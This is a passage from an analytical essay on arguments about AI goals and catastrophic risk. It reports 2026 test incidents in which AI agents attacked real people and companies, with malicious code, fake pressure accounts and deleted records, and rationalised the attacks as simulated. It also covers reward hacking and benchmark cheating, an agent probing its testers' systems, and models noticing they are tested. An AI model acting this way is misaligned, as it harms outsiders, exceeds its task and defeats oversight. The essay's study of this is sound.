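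This is better evidence than any thought experiment about genies, and it counts against the claim that developers can't get machines to act on intentions at all. But shortening an email involves no conflict between the request and the intention behind it. The cases are harder when a system could finish a task by doing something its users would never have wanted.

### Curing cancer

Thorstad quotes such a case from a 2019 book by Russell. People ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on them, because that is the fastest way to find a cure.

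Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it answered that it would not, because the goal was to end suffering and save lives, "not to create unnecessary harm".

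GPT-4o had filled in what the request left out. Thorstad concludes that we can't assume superintelligent systems would understand morality or instructions so poorly that people would need to hard-code crude goals into them. He is right that a system like this has no trouble understanding the request. But even when a system understands a request, developers need some way to make it act on that understanding, and training it with a reward function is one way to do that.

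The exchange is also an easy test. Thorstad named the horrible plan and asked whether GPT-4o approved of it, so the answer shows that GPT-4o could recognise the plan as horrible. It doesn't show which plans GPT-4o would come up with by itself after a week of failed experiments. GPT-4o had no cancer research to finish, so it gave up nothing by refusing. Similarly, a job applicant who says he would never falsify an expense claim shows that he knows the rule, but his actual claims are better evidence of whether he follows it.

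A verbal answer is still some evidence. Talking is a kind of conduct for a chatbot, and a model that refuses to help plan an atrocity has done something good. But we need to know whether the same system gives the same verdict while working on a task. In 2026, several models attacked real targets during tests, and investigators later compared the models' answers with their actions.

### The 2026 incidents

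The incidents happened in cybersecurity challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve protected data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran one challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access left on and some safety filters turned off. In ten of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

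In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project maintained by a stranger and created fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic had found similar incidents in its own testing, and published an assessment of four of them in September 2026. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model then copied user data and deleted records.

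Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four cases this serious, though they involved four different models.

### Replaying the attack

AISI initially could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tried to find out by replaying the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

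A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer.

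Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it went on to prepare, attempt or complete a harmful action in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, this fell to 3 of 25 runs.

Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o could not have revealed this gap between what a model says and what it does. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked but did the opposite when it had a task to finish. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap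 in three models.

### Indifference, mistaken belief or narrow focus?

Perhaps Mythos 5 knew that it was attacking a real person and didn't care. The 16 clarifications that made no difference fit this reading, and so does another of Anthropic's experiments. Researchers replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the malicious package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the evidence.

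Complete indifference doesn't explain all of Mythos 5's behaviour, however. When Anthropic's researchers added one unambiguous line saying that the target was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route. In 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead, which would be pointless if it made no difference to the model whether anyone was real.

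The model may instead have believed that it was in a simulation, as it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. The practice networks were simulated, and according to the instructions in Anthropic's tests, there was no internet. Anthropic accepted this explanation in July, but in September it said that it should not have relied on the model's statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

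It had changed its view partly because Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems but hardly ever did so while working on the task. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1 per cent as real.

Järviniemi and colleagues found the same bias in Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about him, all concluding that he was simulated. Mythos 5 cited as evidence, for instance, that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many real projects do. It sometimes treated timestamps from 2026 as a sign of fakery, although that was the correct year. In 17 per cent of its answers, it argued that no responsible designer would have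 it attack a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. It correctly recognised that attacking a real stranger would be wrong, but used that judgement to justify the attack.

A narrow focus on the task explains both the bias and the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning", probably directed towards completing its task. On this reading, the model gave some weight to whether its actions were acceptable, but its focus on the task distorted its view of the facts until its actions seemed acceptable. Anthropic calls these two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

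Anthropic's tests with reminders support this reading. With no reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing it had read was a message restating the limits of the task, but only 40 per cent of the time when three turns of its own work had followed that message. Placement may also explain why one line worked in Anthropic's experiment and 16 clarifications failed in AISI's. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, whereas AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary.

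Nobody has established where the focus came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. That would be similar to reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some of its training runs, but the bias did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

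This evidence doesn't fit either side of the argument about understanding well. Mythos 5 was worse at recognizing the facts while working than when asked about them, whereas people who give the usual reply tend to picture a machine that sees the facts clearly and pursues its goal regardless. It didn't have an alien goal either. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models tried only to solve the exercises they had been given.

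But Loosemore's prediction does worse. He expected that a machine this inconsistent would either notice and repair itself or be too stupid to be dangerous. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. An internal Anthropic model did notice its mistake and end its attack, but it carried on in most replays. These models are neural networks, which are closer to the design Loosemore favours than to the logic engines he blames.

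The inconsistency didn't make Mythos 5 incompetent either. The attack's success didn't depend on whether the maintainer was a real person, so the model could be wrong about him and still be good at its task. A false belief about a password would have stopped the attack, and the model would have had to correct it.

### Are newer models better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated challenges that offered a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver an attack, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning for not going through with one.

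| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | harmful or out of scope |
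| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, and they mostly refrained for the right reasons. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but it usually stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone ahead.

The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested for misalignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better motives and how much from noticing the test. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the responses to its actions were simulated. It might behave better if it thought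 they were real, but its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

How much the models have improved also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, but Mythos 5 had said the same thing while it was on the real internet.

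## Can something that feels nothing have goals at all?

Järviniemi and colleagues called Mythos 5's behaviour motivated reasoning, but the philosopher John Searle thought that no computer could literally be motivated. In "What Your Computer Can't Know", his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). If he was right, a superintelligence could no more want something than a calculator could, so it would make no sense to worry about what it might want.

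### Searle's argument

Searle divides the world into things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as mountains and molecules, and things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money and marriage. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that he puts a computer's information and computation in the second group. The changing voltages in a laptop count as checking someone's spelling only because people interpret them that way. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle says the same of the information in books and temperature gauges. Real motives, such as hunger, belong in the first group because a man can be hungry even if nobody thinks he is.

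Searle also distinguishes simulating something from duplicating it. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, whereas an artificial heart does. By the same reasoning, a program that simulates wanting something doesn't want it. A machine could have real wants only if it duplicated whatever in the brain causes consciousness, which Searle thought people might manage one day.

He anticipated the question of why behaviour isn't enough. He agreed that it is enough for flying planes, driving cars and winning at chess. But if we fear that a malicious superintelligence will destroy us, he argued, the malice has to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real".

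### Why the fear doesn't depend on real motives

The paperclip maximizer scenario doesn't depend on malice, so a machine's inability to feel real malice is no comfort. Bill Hibbard had found the smiley machine too silly to fear, but he thinks Searle is wrong, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Bostrom had already addressed the issue in an endnote, which Müller and Cannon quote. He thinks a machine could have "true intentionality" (roughly, thoughts that are really about something), but says that this "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". According to a commenter in the forum thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed measuring intelligence by behaviour, and argued that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent.

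Searle's own distinction between what depends on our attitudes and what doesn't helps to show why. Banknotes would be only paper if everyone stopped treating them as money. Perhaps a heat-seeking missile's "goal" depends on our attitudes too, but the missile would still hit the plane even if nobody thought of it as aiming.

The comparison with the heart has a similar problem. A simulated heart doesn't pump blood, but a program that simulates a chess player wins real games, and a program that simulates a banker can move real money if someone connects it to a bank.

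Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, introduced in 1980 in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, even assumes that a system without understanding could behave as if it understood. A man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols, and his answers are so good that people outside think he speaks the language. Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. But if the questions were about how to build a weapon and the people outside followed his answers, the weapon would work just as well as if he had understood them.

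Searle accepts that someone could program robots to kill every human they recognise, but he finds it unrealistic that computers would set out to destroy us because of their own desires. Levine writes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that, on this view, computers are dangerous only as other tools are, when people misuse them.

This leaves out machines that steer towards something nobody wanted. The system that collected shields in a world without monsters had no conscious desire for them, and its designers didn't want it to collect them there. Searle could call this a malfunction, but if the system kept finding new ways to get shields, it would require the same precautions as one that desired them.

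Floridi, whose book Searle had also reviewed, agreed with him that machines can't think. In his reply, Floridi described them as no cleverer than a toaster, but said they were outperforming people at more and more tasks and that the pressing question was what they could now achieve.

### How little it takes to have a goal

Dung favours a deflationary account, on which saying that a system has a goal just describes a pattern in its behaviour. MIRI's test for goal-oriented systems, which the chess engine Stockfish passes, is also based on behaviour. To pass, a system must keep steering towards an outcome, but it doesn't need to feel anything.

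Accounts like this can easily attribute goals to too many things. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and rolls back if someone nudges it, but it would be odd to say that it wants to be there. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* suggests a stricter test. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in a narrow sense, because the simplest explanation of what it does is that it has the goal of hitting its target. The ball doesn't pass this test, because gravity and the shape of the bowl explain its motion just as simply.

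Three more systems show how much the word "goal" can cover:

| System | Outcome it steers towards | What it can work around | What it can't work around |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | a room at 20 degrees | a change in the weather | a broken boiler |
| Chess engine | checkmate | the opponent's moves | someone unplugging the computer |
| Coding agent | a program that passes its tests | error messages, missing software, a design that failed | whatever its access and abilities don't reach |

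Saying the thermostat has a goal saves almost no effort, since "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" already describes everything it does. It also suggests false predictions, such as that the thermostat would call a repairman when the boiler broke, as someone who wanted a warm room would.

It is much more useful to say that a chess engine has a goal. Nobody could follow the millions of positions it examines, but even a beginner can predict that it will avoid being checkmated if it can. Such predictions hold only on the board, as they would for Müller and Cannon's Go program. The engine does nothing to prevent someone from unplugging it, even though that would end its chances of winning.

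A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, can deal with a much wider range of obstacles, perhaps including a rule its users have set. But its goal is harder to identify. It might be steering towards passing the tests, pleasing the user, or doing what the user meant, and these goals usually lead to the same behaviour. They would lead to different behaviour if the agent could pass the tests by deleting them. Whether trained systems behave consistently enough in such cases to have one goal is a separate, empirical question.

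On the deflationary reply to Searle, an unconscious machine can have a goal, but only in a sense in which a thermostat may have one too. Having such a goal doesn't imply that a machine will resist being replaced, since we don't expect that of a thermostat. To predict resistance, we need to know that the machine's pattern of behaviour extends to situations where people try to stop it, and that it can represent itself and those people in its plans. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the relevant abilities as recognising when someone is monitoring the system, understanding its own goals and constraints, and planning accordingly. None of these abilities requires conscious experience, but a system can have a goal without having them.

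How a system learned may also matter. Dung mentions the philosopher Patrick Butlin's claim that systems trained purely by supervised learning, in which they learn to reproduce correct answers, can't have goals. If Butlin is right, a model trained only to predict text might have none. But developers usually also train commercial language models by reinforcement learning, so his claim wouldn't rule out goals in those models.

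### Does intelligence need the values of a living thing?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen, gives a biological reason for doubting that machines have goals of their own. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so natural selection has given it ways of telling good conditions from bad. A bacterium changes direction when food gets scarcer, and an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. An AI system has no such stake in what happens. If the power fails, the computation stops, and the system does nothing to restore it. Its goals come from its users, and Heylighen concludes that present language models have no desire to survive or dominate.

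This claim is about where a machine's goals come from, but a borrowed goal can still be dangerous, just as mercenaries can be dangerous when they fight for someone else's cause. If a company told a capable agent to keep a website running, the agent would have a reason to restore power after an outage, even with no drive to stay alive. Heylighen himself imagines an AI system that tries to save its user's job by digging up material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, but the system in his example doesn't need a selfish desire to commit them.

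He also argues that because intelligence and values evolved together in animals, they can't be separated in machines either. That history alone is weak evidence about machines. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that a human arm needs blood but a robot arm doesn't. The way something arose limits how people can build it only if any design would have the same need.

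Heylighen thinks there is such a need, because of what AI researchers call the frame problem: no agent can examine every sequence of events that might matter. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. For a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{2000}$ possibilities. An intelligent system has to ignore nearly all of them, and Heylighen thinks values are what tell it which ones deserve attention.

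He says language models get this filter from human writing. If a model were asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it would look for materials and machinery, but it would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. If developers forced the model to judge everything by the number of paperclips, it would lose the filter and have too many possibilities to consider.

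The chess example undermines his argument. Stockfish doesn't examine $10^{88}$ sequences either. It discards unpromising moves and scores the positions it reaches by how good they look for winning. This filter serves a single goal and includes no humane concerns.

Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and that a machine acting in the real world would need a much richer filter, perhaps one that only human writing can supply. Even if that is true, knowing what is relevant to an aim doesn't commit anyone to the aim. A burglar and a security guard, for example, pay attention to the same windows for opposite purposes. Heylighen also says that language models need guardrails because users may ask them how to make a bomb, so learning from human writing evidently doesn't stop a model from producing harmful plans.

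He is right that no machine could list everything that might get in its way and work out the best response to each. But a plan doesn't have to be perfect to do harm. Genghis Khan couldn't foresee every obstacle either, and he conquered much of Asia by dealing with them as they came up.

The biological argument rules out a paperclip maximizer that weighs every possible action. It also gives some reason to expect that systems trained on human writing tend to come up with humane plans before monstrous ones. But it doesn't show that every intelligent machine must have values compatible with ours. Heylighen warns that AI agents able to copy themselves with variations could evolve their own values and compete with people for electricity.

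### What would experience change?

*AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes a thought experiment from Russell about whether consciousness matters to the danger. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race, and someone then tells you that it will also be conscious. Russell says this "makes absolutely no difference" and your prediction shouldn't change.

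A machine that feels nothing could still do harm, but its lack of experience would affect how we should treat and judge it. It couldn't suffer or bear anyone real malice, so switching it off wouldn't hurt it, and hating it would make little sense. Courts similarly distinguish murder from accidental killing by the killer's state of mind, even though the victim is dead in both cases.

A machine that felt nothing might also be incapable of sympathy. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, says that computers unable to attribute consciousness to others are "sociopaths", and wants giving them consciousness to be a priority. VanRullen thinks consciousness is necessary for empathy but not sufficient. A torturer, for example, knows what pain is like and uses that knowledge. VanRullen adds that people, who are conscious, have created most of the threats to human survival so far,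 such as nuclear weapons.

Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, reaches the opposite conclusion to Graziano's. He wants developers to design networks that would count as conscious under as few theories of consciousness as possible. A machine with good reason to believe it was not conscious would have no moral reason to resist shutdown for its own sake, and it could not decide that its own happiness mattered more than humanity's survival.

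Hoel concedes that such a machine might still resist for reasons unrelated to itself. This is a large exception, because it covers the paperclip maximizer, which would resist for the sake of paperclips. Hoel's proposal would change people's behavior more than the machines', since people would have fewer qualms about stress-testing AI systems or retiring old ones.

Consciousness might still affect the risk indirectly, if machines need it to become very capable. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) offers some support, suggesting that general intelligence, emotion regulation and perhaps the foundations of consciousness depend on much the same mechanisms. But it notes that the overlap may be an illusion, because researchers were thinking of sophisticated minds when they chose their markers of consciousness.

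If superhuman ability requires consciousness, then a superintelligence would be conscious, and Searle would lose his reason for denying that its motives are real. If it doesn't, an unconscious superintelligence is possible and could do the same damage. Searle had already accepted that computers can win at chess without consciousness, and the man in his Chinese room converses as well as a native speaker without understanding a word of Chinese. That makes it hard for him to escape the dilemma by saying that no unconscious computer will ever act with superhuman skill.

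## Do trained AI systems pursue one fixed goal?

A paperclip maximizer pursues the same goal in every situation, but a coding agent might try to pass the tests in one setting and to please the user in another. Step 2 of the argument for catastrophe is that a superintelligence will keep steering towards some outcome, and step 4 is that training is likely to leave it with the wrong one. Today's systems are not superintelligent, but developers may well use the same training methods on more capable systems, so how today's systems behave is evidence about both steps.

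### What training does with a reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to fix bugs in software. The model attempts a bug many times, and a reward function scores each attempt, say 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then changes the network so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. In one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, each change is

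$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's numerical connections, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the score, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ shows which way to shift the connections to make the action more likely. A score of 1 makes the actions in an attempt more likely, and a score of 0 changes nothing.

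After many such changes, the model may be very good at fixing bugs, but we can't tell from the formula what the model is trying to do. The algorithm uses the score only to set how far it adjusts the network, and the model doesn't have to receive the score as input. So the developer may want working software, the reward function may score passing tests, and the trained model may pursue something different from both.

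Dung thinks the reward function determines a system's final goal, at least in his deflationary sense of "goal", so he takes the fact that designers can choose from many reward functions as evidence for the orthogonality thesis. His best evidence comes from systems that competently maximise a badly written reward, such as the boat that kept circling to collect points. In another case, from Thorstad, designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and the agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

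A common reply is that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. A child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may grow up to love music, or to love performing, or to feel guilty whenever she isn't working. In each case the praise shaped what motivates her, but she need not be seeking praise.

The agent that collected keys and ignored chests is an old and simple example of goal misgeneralisation. Opening a chest takes a key, so collecting keys helped the agent earn reward in training, and it kept collecting them even where this no longer helped. Thorstad describes a similar agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, which led to deforestation in new surroundings.

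These agents are counterexamples to Dung's claim that the reward function determines the goal, even if a goal is only a pattern in behaviour. But they don't support the hope that ability brings good goals. The first agent was skilled at collecting keys, though nobody had wanted it to collect them for their own sake. Dung's case for orthogonality therefore still holds, but developers have less control over a system's goal than his argument suggests.

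Thorstad doubts that modern language models would make such mistakes, because their training text spans nearly every subject and covers a much wider range of situations. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and got an explanation of why that would be a poor strategy. Broad training probably prevents many crude errors. But this test was as easy as his question about curing cancer, because his prompt described the mistake.

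Some evidence suggests that language models, too, acquire preferences that nobody rewarded. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them do the one they chose. When the two tasks were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, the models chose the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The more capable models avoided tedious work more. Any avoidance is odd, and this pattern is odder, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

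The models also nearly always preferred what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. The researchers wrote these by letting models produce whatever they liked, then devising questions that would call for similar answers. Perhaps the easiest choice for a model is what it would have written anyway. Other preferences fit what developers train for, since the models favoured questions where they could be very helpful and avoided ones where an answer might do harm. Training objectives seem to explain only part of what these models prefer.

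### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking is easier to measure than preference, because researchers can see when a system has passed a test without doing the task. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts by AI agents. They counted an attempt as a violation only if the record showed how the agent cheated, that it meant to, and that the cheating was relevant to its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, agents often found the official solution in the project's version history. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which a model cheated at least once.

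| Model | Developer | Passed tasks with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0% |

Cheating rates rose steeply and then fell in the latest models. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the version history or the internet, so the comparison is rough. The comparison also leaves out tasks that a model failed. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 67 per cent and Fable 5.1 on 11 per cent, so most of the improvement is real.

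GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its ability was hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

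METR warns that a fall in such behaviour could be bad news, because models may have learned to avoid detection. That makes GPT-6 Astra's score of zero harder to interpret. The same model tried to attack outsiders in about a third of the simulated security challenges described earlier, so training did not make it follow the rules everywhere.

Other tests also show that rates of cheating vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploits in no runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but in 13.9 per cent of runs for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which tested eight models, at least one model tried to cheat on 18 of the 20 coding tasks, and more models tended to try on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked cheated some of the time, with no clear trend as models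 became more capable. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter as well as its ability.

A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible. Unlike a thermostat, which does nothing about a broken boiler, the model kept looking for a way round the problem, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

Still, a system whose only goal was a high score would presumably cheat whenever it expected to get away with it. Fable 5 cheated on 73 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks but only 1.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks, which Luo and colleagues also examined. Differences in how easy it was to cheat must explain part of the gap, but the results look more like a tendency to cheat in some situations than a single goal pursued everywhere.

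### Does a model that learns to cheat become a villain?

Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues found the same effect in a model they had trained to cheat on harmless tasks by exploiting how they were scored.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked whether models of this kind have a stable bad character. They put 175 clear questions to each model 20 times, and used another model to sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely combine. If $p_k$ is the share of answers taking position $k$, the effective number of positions is

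$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

so a model that always gives compatible answers scores 1, and one that splits evenly between two positions scores 2. Ordinary models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06. The model trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and asked who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts of itself in 20 attempts. The model trained on reward hacks was also among the least consistent, and it had become worse at school mathematics, with its accuracy falling from 94 to 74 per cent.

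These models do seem to have been damaged, but they are poor examples of fixed purpose because their accounts of themselves change from one answer to the next. However, the experiments used small, narrow sets of training examples. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training of models with a political slant, the inconsistency disappeared. A company's much broader training might therefore produce a model that cheats and gives a consistent account of itself.

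### The money pump

There is a theoretical argument that more capable AI systems will be consistent even if today's are not. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay £1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and £10, and a trader offers it three swaps.

| Swap | Fruit afterwards | Money afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
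| Apple for cherry | cherry | £9 |
| Cherry for banana | banana | £8 |
| Banana for apple | apple | £7 |

The agent accepted every swap because it preferred what it was offered, but it now has the apple it began with and £3 less. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no money left, which is why philosophers call it a money pump.

An agent's preferences fit a utility function $U$ if $U(x) > U(y)$ exactly when it prefers $x$ to $y$. The fruit trader's victim can't have one, because it would need

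$$U(\text{apple}) > U(\text{banana}) > U(\text{cherry}) > U(\text{apple}).$$

Coherence arguments, which Bales and colleagues trace to Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, generalise from cases like this. According to these arguments, people could exploit any agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of its utility over the ways things might turn out. The conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced AI would not let itself be exploited, so it would maximise expected utility and have the kind of goals that the argument for catastrophe requires.

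Adam Bales, who co-wrote that review, and Elliott Thornley are among the philosophers who doubt this. Part of their objection is that avoiding exploitation and maximising expected utility are less closely connected than simple versions of the argument require.

Someone can avoid being exploited through a series of trades even if no utility function describes her preferences. Suppose she can't rank a job in law against a job in music, and an extra £1,000 a year for the law job doesn't settle it. (If the two jobs were exactly equal in value to her, any raise would settle it.) She would lose out if she gave up the better-paid law job for the music job, and then gave that up for the law job at the lower salary. She can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down and refusing anything clearly worse. Nobody can then exploit her in this way, but she still hasn't ranked law against music,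 as a utility function would require.

The fruit trader's victim could also notice where the three swaps lead and refuse the first. And it may never meet such a trader. The harm from inconsistency depends on how often someone can exploit it.

If people let AI agents shop for them, inconsistent preference estimates could often lead to bad trades. Some agents ask a language model how much their user would pay for various things, then act on its estimates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that a single utility function can't faithfully reproduce such estimates. For example, the estimated payment that would make a person indifferent to swapping two items should equal the difference between what they would pay for each. The estimates concern a person's preferences, not the model's own, but an agent that traded on them could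 still lose its user's money.

Even a perfectly consistent agent needn't resemble a paperclip maximizer. It could care about a hundred things at once, or about keeping its promises, or only about the next ten minutes, because consistency limits how an agent's preferences fit together but barely limits what they are. Thorstad also points out that many arguments for expecting AI to seek power rely on the assumption that agents optimise goals in roughly this sense, so any doubt about the assumption is also a reason to doubt those arguments.

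### Pseudo-agents

Trained AI systems might be what Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls pseudo-agents. A pseudo-agent tends to bring about some outcome but doesn't maximise a utility function, so it won't take every effective opportunity to do so. No physical system could do all the calculation that maximising would require, so every real agent, including people, is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

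How far a system will go to achieve its goal matters a great deal. Her spectrum starts with a thermostat. A thermostat that also opens and closes the windows is a little further along, and the far end is a system that would renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

Grace suggests that many useful systems could stay near the thermostat end of the spectrum. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if your body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy the house reliably, but it would not tend to look for strange new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent.

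Companies might prefer to buy such systems, just as employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who promotes the company's success in unexpected ways. If single-minded maximisers are as hard to handle as pessimists say, customers will have a reason to avoid them. Grace pictures an economy in which an AI system tries to make Walmart profitable much as a human manager would, by forecasting sales and making strategic plans rather than by building nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains.

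An entity with incoherent preferences might not become coherent by correcting them. Grace's example is an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict in how it ranks oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally. This change looks sensible, but it leaves a cycle: apples beat bananas, which equal oranges, which now equal pears, which beat apples. Grace thinks most corrections would probably go better than this, but she doubts that a series of them must lead to a sensible goal.

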